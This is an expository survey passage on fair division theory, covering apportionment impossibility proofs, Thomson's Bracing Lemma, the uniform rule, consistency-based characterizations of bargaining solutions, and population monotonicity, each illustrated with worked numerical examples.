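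The proof assumes that some method has both properties and always picks a single apportionment. It applies this method to four states with populations of 1, 1, 1 and 6, which share 3 seats. The large state's quota is 2, so the remaining seat goes to one of the small states, which is labeled state 1.

In each of three contests, four states share 8 seats. One of states 2, 3 and 4 has a population of 9, and the others have 1 each. The large state's quota is 6 and each small state's is two thirds, so two of the three small states get a seat. State 1 must be one of them, because otherwise it would have lost its seat while another state whose population had not changed gained one. The other two small states compete for the remaining seat. These are states 3 and 4 when state 2 is large, states 2 and 4 when state 3 is large, and states 2 and 3 when state 4 is large.

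The main step is to show that no state can win one of its contests and lose the other. Suppose state 2 loses to state 3 but beats state 4.

| Problem | Populations | Seats to divide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 2 loses to state 3 | 1, 1, 1, 9 | 8 | 1, 0, 1, 6 |
| State 2 beats state 4 | 1, 1, 9, 1 | 8 | 1, 1, 6, 0 |
| The same contest in a smaller parliament | 2, 1, 6, 1 | 5 | 1, 1, 3, 0 |
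| Test problem | 2, 1, 6, 9 | 10 | 2, 0, 3, 5 or 1, 1, 3, 5 or 1, 0, 4, 5 |

In the third row, state 2 must win again, because neither its population nor state 4's has changed since the second row. In the test problem, the quotas leave one spare seat for state 1, 2 or 3, and every choice breaks the requirement. If state 2 gets it, state 4 has one seat fewer than in the first row and state 2 has one more, although neither population has changed. If state 1 or state 3 gets it, that state has one seat more than in the third row and state 2 has one fewer, again with unchanged populations.

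The same argument works for states 3 and 4, and with the win and the loss reversed. Each of the three states must therefore win both of its contests or lose both. At least two of them must then have the same record, which is impossible because one of those two won the contest between them and the other lost it. Varshney writes this as three yes-or-no variables that would have to satisfy A = B, B = C and C ≠ A.

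### What the new proof adds

Balinski and Young's 1980 impossibility theorem for four or more states assumed other properties, including anonymity. Gölz, Peters and Procaccia (2022), in *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins*, needed to avoid these assumptions because they wanted to choose a method by lottery, so that every state would get exactly its quota on average. Each method in the lottery may favour particular states, as long as this favouritism balances out across the lottery.

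The proof uses five states, one with a population of 824 and four with 44 each, and keeps the number of seats at 10. The large state's quota is 8.24, so it gets 8 or 9 seats.

If the large state gets 9 seats, one small state gets the last seat. Suppose that small state's population then grows to 222. The quotas now allow the large state at most 7 seats and the growing state at most 2, so at least one seat goes to another small state, which had none before. This other small state has gained and the large state has lost, although neither one's population has changed.

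If the large state gets 8 seats, two small states get one each. If the other two small states then shrink to a population of 1, the large state's quota rises to 9.02. It therefore gets at least 9 seats, leaving at most one for the two states that had one each. One of them loses its seat while the large state gains, again with no change in either state's population.

The second case needs four small states, two with a seat and two without. Varshney uses one state fewer by linking choices made in several problems, but these problems involve parliaments of different sizes (3, 5, 8 and 10 seats). As far as Varshney knows, it is still an open question whether four states are enough when the number of seats is fixed, without assumptions such as anonymity.

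The conflict disappears if one asks only that no state lose a seat when the parliament grows. Balinski and Young's *Quota method* achieves this for any number of states while staying within the quota. It assigns seats one at a time. Of the states that can take another seat without exceeding their quota rounded up, the one with the most inhabitants per seat, counting the new seat, gets it. But the method is not coherent, and Balinski and Young report that no anonymous, coherent method always stays within the quota.

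## How larger problems fix smaller ones: the Bracing Lemma

Most inferences so far have gone from small problems to large ones, but a large problem can also determine the choice in a smaller one. A fairness criterion may leave several options open in a small problem but only one in a larger problem that contains it. A consistent solution that respects the criterion must pick that option in the larger problem. When the extra people leave, consistency requires the solution to give those who remain the same shares in the small problem.

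### Two objects and some money

Two people share objects a and b and 10 units of money. Each gets one object and judges a bundle by adding the money to the object's value. Person 1 values a at 10 and b at 4, and person 2 values a at 6 and b at 4. Every envy-free allocation is efficient here, so a must go to person 1.

Let m be the money that goes with a. Person 1 does not envy person 2 if 10 + m is at least 4 + (10 − m), so m must be at least 2. Person 2 does not envy person 1 if 4 + (10 − m) is at least 6 + m, so m can be at most 4. No-envy therefore allows any split of the money from (2, 8) to (4, 6).

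Suppose we want to single out (3, 7). We add a third person, an object c and 5 more units of money. Persons 1 and 2 value c at 8 and 6, and the newcomer values a, b and c at 8, 4 and 6. The table shows what each bundle is worth to each person if the newcomer gets c and the 5 units.

| | a with 3 | b with 7 | c with 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 (holds a) | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| Person 2 (holds b) | 9 | 11 | 11 |
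| Person 3 (holds c) | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Nobody envies anybody, but now any change in how the money is divided would create envy. If c came with over 2 units more than a, person 1 would envy person 3, and if the difference were smaller than 2, person 3 would envy person 1, so it must be exactly 2. Comparing persons 2 and 3 in the same way shows that b must come with exactly 2 units more than c. Since the three amounts add up to 15, they must be 3 for a, 7 for b and 5 for c.

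The other envy-free allocations differ only in who holds which bundle. For example, persons 1 and 3 could swap bundles, and both would be as well off as before.

### The lemma and its proof

A *subsolution* of a solution T is a solution that picks only allocations T also picks. Thomson's *Bracing Lemma* concerns a consistent subsolution S of T. It assumes that for every problem D, faced by a group N, and every allocation x that T picks for D, there is a larger problem D′ with an allocation x′ such that:

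1. x′ is the only allocation that T picks for D′.
2. The part of x′ that belongs to N is x.
3. If everyone outside N leaves with their part of x′, the problem that remains is D.

The conclusion is that S and T are the same solution.

To prove the lemma, let x be any allocation that T picks for D, and let D′ be the larger problem that goes with it. S must pick something for D′, and it can pick only what T picks, which is x′ alone. So S picks x′ for D′ and, by consistency, x for D. Since x could be any of T's choices for D, S picks all of them.

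The name comes from carpentry. A frame of boards with one nail at each corner can lean to either side until someone nails a diagonal brace across it, and in the lemma the newcomers act as the braces.

### No selection from no-envy

In the example, the larger problem has several envy-free allocations, so the lemma does not apply directly. Tadenuma and Thomson therefore add a condition they call neutrality, which differs from the relabelling condition of the same name in the first section. A solution is *neutral* in their sense if, whenever it picks an allocation, it also picks every allocation that people can reach by exchanging bundles without making anyone better or worse off.

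A neutral, consistent solution that picks only envy-free allocations must pick at least one in the three-person problem. It picks the one in the table because it is neutral, and it picks (3, 7) for the first two people because it is consistent.

The same method works for any envy-free allocation and any number of people, and it needs only one newcomer. The newcomer is indifferent between their own bundle and anyone else's, and everyone else is indifferent between their own bundle and the newcomer's. Envy-freeness between the newcomer and each other person then determines the difference between the amounts of money that go with their two objects. These differences and the total amount of money determine how much goes with each object.

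This implies Tadenuma and Thomson's theorem that, if each person gets one object, the only neutral and consistent subsolution of no-envy is no-envy itself. In the example, splitting the difference between the extremes gives (3, 7), but we could just as well brace (2, 8). If persons 1 and 2 both value c at 7, and the newcomer values a, b and c at 10, 4 and 7, then no-envy forces amounts of 2, 8 and 5. The two-person problem is the same as before, so a consistent solution has to accept both divisions.

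This argument needs the version of consistency in which preferences cover only the remaining objects. Otherwise the values that persons 1 and 2 attach to c would be part of the original problem, and we could not choose them freely.

Bilateral consistency is a weaker requirement. According to Thomson, many neutral subsolutions of no-envy satisfy it, though all of them agree with no-envy for two people. As the example shows, this is because bracing a two-person problem takes only three people, and bilateral consistency covers the step from three people to two but not the step from four to three. If such a subsolution is also conversely consistent, the Elevator Lemma implies that it picks every envy-free allocation for larger groups too, since no-envy is consistent and agrees with it on pairs.

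The theorem also depends on each person getting just one object. For the case where people can hold several, Carmen Beviá found smaller consistent solutions inside the set of envy-free and efficient allocations.

### A single prize

The result changes if there is only one object, such as a prize, so that one person receives it and everyone else gets only money. Thomson and Tadenuma (1993) study this case in *The fair allocation of an indivisible good when monetary compensations are possible*.

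Suppose three people value the prize at 12, 6 and 3, and there are 30 units of money. Person 1 must get the prize, and the two losers must get equal amounts, or one would envy the other. Let g be how much more money each loser gets than the winner. Person 2 doesn't envy the winner if g is at least 6, and the winner doesn't envy the losers if g is at most 12. Persons 1, 2 and 3 can therefore get anything from 6, 12 and 12 to 2, 14 and 14 units of money.

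Newcomers cannot force g to be 9. They cannot bring another prize, so if person 1 is still to win, they can only be losers. A loser who values the prize at 9 rules out any g below 9 but leaves every g from 9 to 12 possible. The only value newcomers can force is g = 12, which happens when one of the losers values the prize at 12.

At that allocation, the winner is indifferent between winning and losing. The solution that always picks such allocations is called the *winner's curse solution*. It is consistent, and Thomson reports that every neutral and consistent subsolution of no-envy contains it. So when there is a single prize, some consistent solutions are narrower than no-envy, and the narrowest neutral one is the worst for the winner.

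This is an instance of a weaker form of the lemma. If only some of T's allocations can be braced, a consistent subsolution of T must include those but may leave out others.

With two or more identical prizes, no-envy again has no smaller neutral and consistent subsolution, but bracing requires adding two newcomers. To force g = 9, we add two who each value a prize at 9. One gets a new prize and the winners' amount of money, which rules out any g above 9. The other gets no prize and the losers' amount, which rules out any g below 9.

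### Approximate bracing and the uniform rule

When people divide hours of work, bracing usually works only approximately. It leads to the uniform rule. If people's favourite amounts add up to more than the hours available, this rule gives each person the smaller of their favourite amount and a common number λ. If they add up to less, it gives each person the larger of the two.

Suppose persons 1 and 2 have 4 hours to divide, and their favourite amounts are 1 and 5 hours. The uniform rule gives them 1 and 3. If they judge amounts by distance from their favourite, person 1 could also get any smaller amount without causing envy or inefficiency. It might therefore seem that a consistent solution could leave out the uniform allocation.

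To show that it is not, Thomson adds two people and doubles the hours to 8. Person 3's favourite amount is 1 hour, like person 1's, and person 4's is 3 hours, which is person 2's uniform share. Both newcomers strongly dislike getting less than their favourite amount. For some small ε, person 3 finds 1 − ε hours as bad as 8, and person 4 finds 3 − ε hours as bad as 8.

Consider any efficient and envy-free allocation for the four. The favourites add up to 10, so nobody gets more than their favourite amount. The rest follows in four steps:

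1. Persons 1 and 3 get the same amount, since they have the same favourite and whoever got less would envy the other.
2. These two get at most 2 hours together, so persons 2 and 4 get at least 6. Person 4 gets at most 3, so person 2 gets at least 3.
3. Person 3 must get at least 1 − ε, or they would envy person 2. So person 1 gets at least 1 − ε too. For the same reason, person 4 gets at least 3 − ε.
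4. That leaves at most 3 + 3ε for person 2.

When the newcomers leave, a consistent solution must therefore pick a division close to (1, 3), for a total close to 4 hours. Both get closer to these values as ε shrinks.

The last step requires continuity: if the amounts to be divided approach a limit, and the allocations a solution picks for them also approach a limit, then the solution must pick the limiting allocation for the limiting amount. The solution therefore has to pick (1, 3) for 4 hours. Similar constructions work for larger groups, though they can require almost as many newcomers as there were people originally. This explains why the uniform allocation appeared at every step when we built consistent solutions one group size at a time.

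Dagan's theorem, which singles out the uniform rule among bilaterally consistent rules, needs no continuity. Its proof, as Thomson presents it, also uses four people. It starts with any two people, adds two others who have the same favourite amounts but whose preferences may otherwise differ, and doubles the hours. Efficiency and no-envy imply that people with the same favourite amount get equal shares, so each pair gets the original number of hours. Consistency then requires the rule to divide those hours the same way for either pair on its own. The rule's division of a given number of hours between two people can therefore depend only on their favourite amounts.

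Suppose the rule divided the 4 hours into 0.5 and 3.5. Person 1, who wants 1 hour, may well prefer 0.5 to 3.5. But someone else with the same favourite might prefer 3.5, and the rule would have to give that person 0.5 as well, which would cause envy. Only the uniform division avoids envy for all preferences with the same favourites. Because the uniform rule is conversely consistent, the result extends from pairs to all groups.

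Other characterizations do not assume efficiency. Ehlers proved in 2002 that the uniform rule is the only bilaterally consistent rule that meets the equal-division lower bound and a limited form of resource monotonicity. This form requires a change in the amount to be divided to affect everyone in the same direction, but only if there is too little to satisfy everyone both before and after the change, or too much both times. Kesten showed in 2006 that no-envy can replace the equal-division lower bound.

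### Lies that are obviously worth telling

The uniform rule is also strategy-proof, and recent work combines consistency with a weaker requirement than strategy-proofness. A person who does not know what others will report may fail to notice that a lie would help. A lie is an *obvious manipulation* if it sometimes helps and every outcome it could lead to is better than some outcome that telling the truth could lead to. A rule is *non-obviously manipulable* if no one ever has an obvious manipulation.

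This condition alone excludes far fewer rules than strategy-proofness does. In *Not Obviously Manipulable Allotment Rules*, Arribillaga and Bonifacio describe a large family of rules that satisfy it together with efficiency and a minimal fairness condition, the *equal division guarantee*. Under this guarantee, anyone whose favourite amount is exactly an equal share must get that amount.

*Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* (Arribillaga and Bonifacio, 2024) proves that, among efficient rules that meet the equal division guarantee and are not obviously manipulable, only the uniform rule is consistent.

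The easy part of the proof covers the case where there is too little to go round and everyone wants at least an equal share. Everyone must then get an equal share, because anyone who got less could claim that an equal share was their favourite amount and be certain to receive it.

It is harder to show that someone who wants less than an equal share must get all they want. The three colleagues from earlier want 4, 5 and 1 hours and have 6 to divide. Suppose a rule gives the third colleague only 0.6 hours. This colleague could secure an equal share of 2 hours by lying, but may prefer 0.6 to 2, in which case lying doesn't help.

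The proof makes it useful by adding people. Suppose 21 newcomers want 0.8 hours each and bring 16.8 hours of work. There are now 24 people and 22.8 hours, so an equal share is 0.95. We can choose the newcomers' preferences so that they prefer 0.95 to anything below 0.8. Each newcomer must then get exactly 0.8, because efficiency rules out more and anyone who got less could obviously gain by claiming to want 0.95.

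If the newcomers leave with their 0.8 hours each, the original problem remains. By consistency, the third colleague must have had 0.6 hours in the large group too. But an equal share in the large group is 0.95 hours, which is closer to the 1 hour this colleague wants and also below it. Claiming to want 0.95 therefore becomes an obvious manipulation, so the rule must give the third colleague the full hour. Once that colleague leaves, the other two have 5 hours to divide and both want more than half, so they get 2.5 each, as under the uniform rule.

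None of the four conditions is redundant. When there is too little work, for example, we could serve people in increasing order of their favourite amounts, which would give the colleagues 4, 1 and 1. Combined with the uniform rule for when there is too much work, this method is efficient and consistent and meets the equal division guarantee. But the second colleague, who wants 5 hours and gets 1, could get 2 by claiming to want 2.

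The result also relies on single-peaked preferences. *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* allows any preferences with a single favourite amount. It reports that, even without consistency, no rule that considers only the favourite amount in each person's own report can be efficient, be non-obviously manipulable and meet the guarantee.

### Making a bargaining problem symmetric

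Adding newcomers can also determine the solution to a small problem by making it part of a symmetric one. Terje Lensberg used this idea to characterize the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of utilities.

Nash characterized his solution using *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires that the choice stay the same when options other than the chosen one are removed. *Stability and the Nash solution* (Lensberg, 1988) replaces this axiom with consistency, there called multilateral stability. The Nash solution is the only consistent solution that always picks a single efficient outcome, is anonymous, and is *scale invariant*, meaning that changing the units of someone's utility only converts the outcome to the new units.

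For example, suppose two people can have any utilities that add up to at most 6, except that the first can never get more than 5. The Nash solution gives them 3 each. Other answers seem possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the second person more, because the most that person could get is 6 rather than 5.

We now add a third person and build a larger problem from three copies of the original:

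- Persons 1 and 2 play their original roles while person 3 gets 3.
- Persons 2 and 3 play the roles of the first and second person while person 1 gets 3.
- Persons 3 and 1 play those roles while person 2 gets 3.

The larger problem consists of all the outcomes in these copies, all mixtures of them, and any outcome that gives some people less and no one more. The problem is unchanged if person 1 takes person 2's name, person 2 takes person 3's and person 3 takes person 1's, so an anonymous solution that picks one outcome must give all three the same utility. The utilities in every copy add up to at most 9, so by efficiency each person gets 3.

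If person 3 leaves with 3, the other two can choose among all outcomes in which person 3 gets 3. In this example, those are exactly the outcomes of the original problem. Consistency therefore requires the solution to give each of the two 3 in the original problem too.

The last step is not always this easy. If the first person could get at most 4, mixing the outcomes (6, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 6) in equal parts would give (4.5, 1.5, 3). When person 3 left, the others would have an option that the original problem did not include. Thomson explains that the construction then needs more newcomers. The number depends on how far the straight part of the boundary extends on either side of the Nash outcome. If the boundary is curved there, the proof also needs a continuity argument.

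Scale invariance covers problems in which the Nash solution gives people unequal utilities, since one can change the units of utility to make them equal. In earlier work from 1987, Lensberg dropped both anonymity and scale invariance. The solutions that remain maximise a sum of functions, one for each person's utility.

Sobolev's 1975 characterization of the prenucleolus also embeds a game in a more symmetric one, though in a much more complicated way. Characterizations of the core use the Bracing Lemma itself. Tadenuma showed in 1992 that, for games with a nonempty core, the core is the only solution that satisfies complement consistency and gives every player at least what they could earn alone.

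### Copying people

The arguments for objects and hours show that a consistent solution must include certain allocations. Adding people can also show that it must exclude others. Thomson uses *replication invariance* to show this for the division of several goods. This property requires that if a solution picks an allocation, it also picks the copied allocation when every person is copied the same number of times and the resources grow in proportion.

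Suppose person 1 receives 4 apples and 4 pears, and person 2 receives 8 apples and 1 pear. Person 1 values a bundle at the number of apples times the number of pears, while person 2 cares much more about apples. We can choose person 2's preferences so that the allocation is efficient and both fruits have a supporting price of 1. At these prices, the bundles are worth 8 and 9, so this is not an equal-division Walrasian allocation.

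It still meets the equal-division lower bound. An equal share is 6 apples and 2.5 pears. Person 1 rates that share at 15 and their own bundle at 16, and person 2 also prefers their own bundle.

A replication-invariant solution that picks this allocation must also pick the one in which there are three copies of each person, each holding the original's bundle. Now let two copies of person 2 leave. By consistency, the other four must keep their bundles, which total 20 apples and 13 pears. An equal share is now 5 apples and 3.25 pears, which person 1 rates at 16.25. Person 1 prefers this to their own bundle, so the allocation violates the lower bound.

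The general proof works the same way. If preferences are smooth, enough copies of the person whose bundle is worth less always produce such a violation, as in the earlier argument from converse consistency. So if a replication-invariant and consistent solution picks only efficient allocations that meet the lower bound, those allocations must be equal-division Walrasian.

The earlier argument used converse consistency to build the larger allocation from acceptable pairs. This one uses replication invariance to obtain the larger allocation, then consistency to remove the people who are not needed. Thomson reports that the theorem holds without replication invariance in a model with a continuum of people.

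### When newcomers cannot help

The apples and pears example also shows a limit of bracing. Neither person envies the other, but no newcomers can make the larger problem have only one envy-free allocation in which these two keep their bundles. Under the usual assumptions, every larger problem has an equal-division Walrasian allocation, which is always envy-free. If there were only one envy-free allocation, it would have to be this one. The Walrasian solution is consistent, so when the newcomers left, persons 1 and 2 would hold an equal-division Walrasian allocation. This is impossible because their bundles have unequal values, 8 and 9.

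The same reasoning applies whenever a solution contains a smaller consistent solution. Newcomers can never single out an allocation that the smaller solution excludes, which is why they could force only the winner's curse allocation in the prize example.

Thomson describes how one might still try to brace an envy-free allocation of several goods. The obvious approach is to give a newcomer a bundle that the others find as good as their own, and to make the newcomer indifferent between that bundle and each of theirs. This worked for objects because the newcomer brought a new object, and we could choose how much the others liked it. With goods such as apples and pears, the others' preferences over every possible bundle are already fixed.

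### A limit on the number of participants

All these arguments assume that more people can always join. In some situations, it is more natural to assume a maximum number of participants, and the results are then weaker.

Suppose that at most three people can ever share objects and money. A newcomer can still join any two people, so a neutral and consistent subsolution of no-envy must pick every envy-free allocation for two. But nobody can join a group of three, so for three people the solution could pick only the envy-free allocations that minimize the largest amount of money that goes with any object. This is consistent because when one person leaves, the other two still have an envy-free allocation, and the solution picks every envy-free allocation for two. Tadenuma and Thomson's theorem therefore fails for groups of the maximum size but still holds for smaller ones.

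Like Thomson's hybrid in the first section, this solution is stricter for the largest groups than for smaller ones. If there is no maximum group size, bracing rules out this pattern for objects and money, because any group for which the solution became stricter would be part of an even larger group.

Other proofs lose more, because the number of newcomers they need has no upper limit. If a rule gave the third colleague 0.99 hours instead of 0.6, the argument from obvious manipulations would need more than 300 newcomers to expose the problem. With a maximum of 100 participants, that proof could still rule out large departures from the uniform rule, but not ones this small. The same is true of the replication argument, which needs more and more copies as the values of the two bundles get closer. Even Dagan's proof, which adds only two people, needs groups of four to determine how two people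 should divide their work.

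## Population monotonicity: removing people without their shares

Under the Talmud rule, the widows with claims of 100, 200 and 300 share 200 as 50, 75 and 75. Because the rule is consistent, the first two keep their awards if the third leaves with her 75. But the third widow might instead give up her claim and leave the whole 200 to the others. The first widow then concedes 100 to the second and they split the other 100, which gives them 50 and 150.

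*Population monotonicity* requires that when some people leave without their shares, nobody who remains loses. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues state this for money claims as an inequality. If N is part of a larger group N′, and the claims of N alone still add up to at least E, then each member of N gets at least as much when N divides E as when N′ does. Equivalently, nobody already present gains when a newcomer arrives with a claim but brings no money.

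The axiom doesn't specify who should benefit from a departure. In the example, the second widow gets all of the extra 75, which is allowed because the first widow doesn't lose anything.

### Leaving with a share, then handing it back

Leaving with nothing has the same effect on the others as leaving with a share and then returning it. If the third widow leaves with her 75, consistency keeps the other two at 50 and 75. If she then returns the 75, they have 200 to divide instead of 125, and under resource monotonicity neither of them can lose. Any consistent and resource monotonic rule is therefore population monotonic, including all the parametric rules, of which the Talmud rule is one.

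For money claims, consistency and resource monotonicity together are equivalent to a single axiom, *population-and-resource monotonicity*, as Calleja and Llerena (2023) note. This axiom requires that when the group, the endowment or both change, everyone present both before and after is affected in the same direction. It implies consistency because, when somebody leaves with their award, the others still have the same total to share. They cannot all gain or all lose, so nobody's award changes. Conversely, under consistency, the awards of those present both times depend only on how much they have in total, and under resource monotonicity, these awards can only move in the same direction as that total.

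Chun (1999), in *Equivalence of axioms for bankruptcy problems*, shows that for money claims this combined axiom is also equivalent to converse consistency, under minor additional requirements. Chun adds that in most other models such axioms are not directly related.

Population monotonicity alone does not imply consistency. The random arrival rule is population monotonic because, in any order of arrival, an additional person can only reduce what is left for those who come later. The rule is also endowment monotonic, but it is not consistent.

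### Ceilings instead of exact awards

The Talmud and random arrival rules are both population monotonic and agree on every two-person problem, but the Talmud rule gives the three widows 50, 75 and 75, while the random arrival rule gives them 33.3, 83.3 and 83.3. So population monotonicity does not determine the rule for larger groups from the rule for pairs, even when combined with endowment monotonicity, anonymity and equal treatment of equals, which both rules also satisfy.

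The reason is that it only sets upper limits. Concede-and-divide would split the 200 between two of the widows as follows:

| Claims of the pair | Division of 200 |
|---|---|
| 100 and 200 | 50 and 150 |
| 100 and 300 | 50 and 150 |
| 200 and 300 | 100 and 100 |

When all three widows are present, none may get more than she gets in either of her two pairs. The first can therefore get at most 50, and the others at most 100 each. These limits add up to 250, which is 50 more than there is to divide, so many divisions satisfy them. These include the two above, the proportional division, and even 0, 100 and 100.

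Under consistency, if any two widows pool what they received and divide it again by the same rule, each must get the same amount as before. If one widow has more than in the consistent division and another has less, that pair fails the test. Population monotonicity requires only an inequality, so it allows such a shift as long as both widows stay below their ceilings.

A stricter version of the axiom requires that when someone with a positive claim arrives, everyone else with a positive claim receives less. *Allocation under unknown overlaps* compares several rules by this standard. The Talmud and random arrival rules both fail it. If two people claim 200 and 100 from an estate of 200, both rules give them 150 and 50. If a third person then arrives with a claim of 100, the awards become 100, 50 and 50, so the second person loses nothing.

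The max-entropy rule satisfies the strict version, giving about 116.7, 41.7 and 41.7. So does O'Neill's *minimal overlap rule*, which gives 133.3, 33.3 and 33.3. This rule treats each claim as covering specific parts of the estate, arranges the claims to overlap as little as possible, and divides each part equally among those who claim it. Both rules agree with concede-and-divide on pairs, so even the strict version allows more than one extension. The Talmud rule, the only consistent extension, does not satisfy it.

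Some two-person rules that have no consistent extension do have a population-monotonic one. For example, we can extend the average of equal awards and equal losses by using the same average for every group size. Equal awards and equal losses are both population monotonic, so when someone leaves with nothing, neither rule gives any remaining person less, and the average doesn't either.

But the ceilings can also be too low. In the example with cyclic priorities, three people claim 1 each and have 1 to divide. Each person gets nothing when paired with the person who has priority over them, so all three ceilings are zero. The 1 can't be divided within those ceilings, so this two-person rule has no population monotonic extension either.

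### Thomson's theorems on bargaining

Population monotonicity can still determine a unique rule when combined with enough other axioms. In bargaining theory, when a person leaves with nothing, the others choose among the feasible outcomes that give that person a utility of zero. *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* proves that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only one that satisfies population monotonicity, efficiency, anonymity, scale invariance and continuity.

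To see how the proof works for two people, suppose they can have utilities of (0, 10), (9, 4), (10, 0) or any mixture of these, and can always settle for less. Each can get at most 10, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them equal utilities of 6.

We now add a third person and build a larger problem from four parts:

- Persons 1 and 2 play their original roles while person 3 gets 0.
- Persons 2 and 3 play those roles while person 1 gets 0.
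- Persons 3 and 1 play those roles while person 2 gets 0.
- All three can also get 6 each.

As in Lensberg's proof for the Nash solution, we include all mixtures and all outcomes that give people less. Rotating the three people around the cycle leaves the problem unchanged, so an anonymous solution gives them all the same utility. The utilities add up to at most 18, so by efficiency each person gets 6.

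If person 3 leaves with nothing, the other two face the original problem. Population monotonicity requires that each still get at least 6, and only (6, 6) gives them both that much.

Scale invariance extends the argument to people with different maximum utilities. Larger groups can require more newcomers. Continuity extends the argument to problems in which one person could gain without making the others worse off.

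The Nash solution also gives each person 6 in the larger problem, but it gives the first two 7.5 and 5 when they are alone, because 7.5 × 5 is more than 6 × 6. Person 2 therefore drops from 6 to 5 when person 3 gives up everything. Since the Nash solution is consistent, this loss must come from the second of the two steps above. The others stay at 6 each if person 3 leaves with 6, but making that utility available to them widens their options in a way that favours person 1.

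So the choice of linking axiom affects even what two people get. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both satisfy efficiency, anonymity and scale invariance. Adding consistency leads to the Nash solution, while adding population monotonicity and continuity leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

Thomson also wrote a 1983 paper on the egalitarian solution, which equalises utilities. Lahiri's *Problems of Fair Division and the Egalitarian Solution* (1999) gives simple proofs of two characterizations of this solution with a variable population. Replacing scale invariance in the list above with independence of irrelevant alternatives yields the egalitarian solution.

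The same example shows why. Suppose three people can have any utilities that add up to at most 18, so that by anonymity and efficiency they get 6 each. Now remove every outcome that gives the first two a combination unavailable in the original problem. The outcome (6, 6, 6) is still available, so by independence the solution still picks it. Every combination from the original problem also remains, because the first two people's utilities there never add up to more than 13. If the third person leaves with nothing, the first two therefore face the original problem again, and each must get at least 6, as before. This argument does not use the fact that both people have the same maximum, so it leads to equal utilities even when their maximums differ.

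### When there can be too much to divide

A colleague's departure can make those who stay worse off. If people share hours of work and there is already more work than they want, the others have to do the departing colleague's hours too. When preferences are single-peaked, economists therefore require only that a change in the group affect everyone who is present before and after it in the same direction.

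Even this requirement is demanding. Suppose two people want 1 and 4 hours of work and have 6 hours to divide. This is more than they want, so the uniform rule gives them 2 and 4. If a third person who wants 5 hours arrives, there is too little work, and the rule gives the three 1, 2.5 and 2.5. The first person gains from the arrival and the second loses. Thomson reports that the requirement is incompatible with no-envy and with the equal-division lower bound.

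*One-sided population monotonicity* avoids this by applying only when there is too little both before and after the change, or too much both times. Among rules that always pick an efficient and envy-free allocation, only the uniform rule satisfies both this property and replication invariance. Thomson proved this assuming that each person considers getting nothing exactly as good as getting some sufficiently large amount.

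The three colleagues with favourite amounts of 4, 5 and 1 hours show why other envy-free divisions fail. If they judge amounts by distance from their favourite, dividing 6 hours into 3, 3 and 0 is efficient and envy-free. Suppose a rule picks this division, and three newcomers arrive with the same preferences as the second colleague.

There is still too little work, so nobody gets more than their favourite amount. The original colleagues cannot all keep their hours, because the newcomers would then have none and envy them. So the change must be for the worse, and the third colleague must stay at 0. Everyone else must then get either 0 or at least 2 hours, because otherwise this colleague would envy them.

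The second colleague and the three newcomers have the same preferences, so they must get equal amounts. They cannot get 2 hours each, because that would take 8 hours and there are only 6, so they get nothing. That leaves 6 hours for the first colleague, who wants only 4. The rule therefore cannot pick 3, 3 and 0.

If the third colleague gets slightly too little instead of nothing, the range of amounts that would cause envy is narrower, and the others' hours might jump over that range when a newcomer arrives. Replication invariance rules this out, because with many copies of each colleague, such a jump would free far more hours than one newcomer could take.

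More recent work considers people who already have hours of their own and want to reallocate them, such as teachers whose other duties have changed. In this model a newcomer brings hours as well as preferences. Bonifacio (2023), in *Variable population manipulations of reallocation rules in economies with single-peaked preferences*, imposes one-sided population monotonicity and three other conditions:

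- Nobody ends up worse off than with their initial hours.
- Changing someone's preferences without changing their favourite amount does not affect what they get.
- If the initial hours increase and there is still too little afterwards, nobody loses. If there is already too much before the increase, nobody gains.

These conditions lead to a family of efficient *iterative rules*, which adjust people's hours step by step. Only one of them, the uniform reallocation rule, ensures that nobody would prefer another person's trade to their own, where such a trade is possible. When there is too little work, everyone who wants more hours adds the same number, but nobody goes past their favourite amount. For example, suppose three teachers have 3, 4 and 3 hours and want 6, 5 and 1. The third gives up 2 hours, and the others take one each.

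Bonifacio also asks whether people can gain by changing who takes part. Under every iterative rule, no one can stay away with their hours and later trade with a participant so that both do better than if everyone had taken part. But under each of these rules, a participant can sometimes gain by giving another person, in advance, the trade the rule would have assigned to that person, who then stays away.

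### Markets and envy

The equal-division Walrasian solution is consistent but not population monotonic. Suppose three people share 12 apples and 6 pears. Person 1 wants five apples for every pear, person 2 wants five pears for every apple, and person 3 wants only apples. The table shows what they get if they start from equal shares and trade at market-clearing prices.

| | All three present | After person 3 leaves with nothing |
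|---|---|---|
| Price of a pear | 1 apple | 7 apples |
| Person 1 | 5 apples, 1 pear | 11.25 apples, 2.25 pears |
| Person 2 | 1 apple, 5 pears | 0.75 apples, 3.75 pears |
| Person 3 | 6 apples | |

When person 3 leaves, person 2's initial share grows from 4 apples and 2 pears to 6 apples and 3 pears. Person 2 still ends up worse off, because they sell apples to buy pears and apples lose most of their value. The solution is not resource monotonic either, so its consistency does not make it population monotonic.

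Kim (2004), in *Population monotonic rules for fair allocation problems*, proves that when people divide several goods, no solution that always picks efficient and envy-free allocations is population monotonic. The difficulty therefore extends well beyond markets. According to Thomson, the proof needs at least eight people, so this conflict would not appear in groups of two or three.

Kim's result still holds if we replace no-envy with the much weaker *no-domination*, under which nobody may get more of one good than someone else and at least as much of every other. It holds even if we require only that nobody's bundle be smaller than some tiny fixed percentage of another person's, though the proof needs more people as the percentage gets smaller.

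These proofs use goods that people want in nearly fixed proportions, as in the example. The equal-division Walrasian solution is population monotonic if a higher price for one good never reduces demand for the others and people buy more of every good when they get richer.

The equal-division lower bound, unlike no-envy, is always compatible with efficiency and population monotonicity. One solution that satisfies all three is a form of egalitarian equivalence. It makes everyone as well off as they would be with a fraction of all the goods, where the fraction is the same for everyone and as large as possible. Equal division gives each of n people 1/n of the goods, so the largest possible fraction is at least 1/n and the solution meets the lower bound. If somebody leaves with nothing, the largest possible fraction for the others is at least as large as before, so none of them loses.

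With the 12 apples and 6 pears, the fraction rises from about 48% with three people to about 71% when person 3 leaves. Person 2's share grows from about 2.9 pears to 4.3, with enough apples to match. The solution compares everyone with a common standard instead of with one another. By Kim's theorem, it must sometimes leave someone envious.

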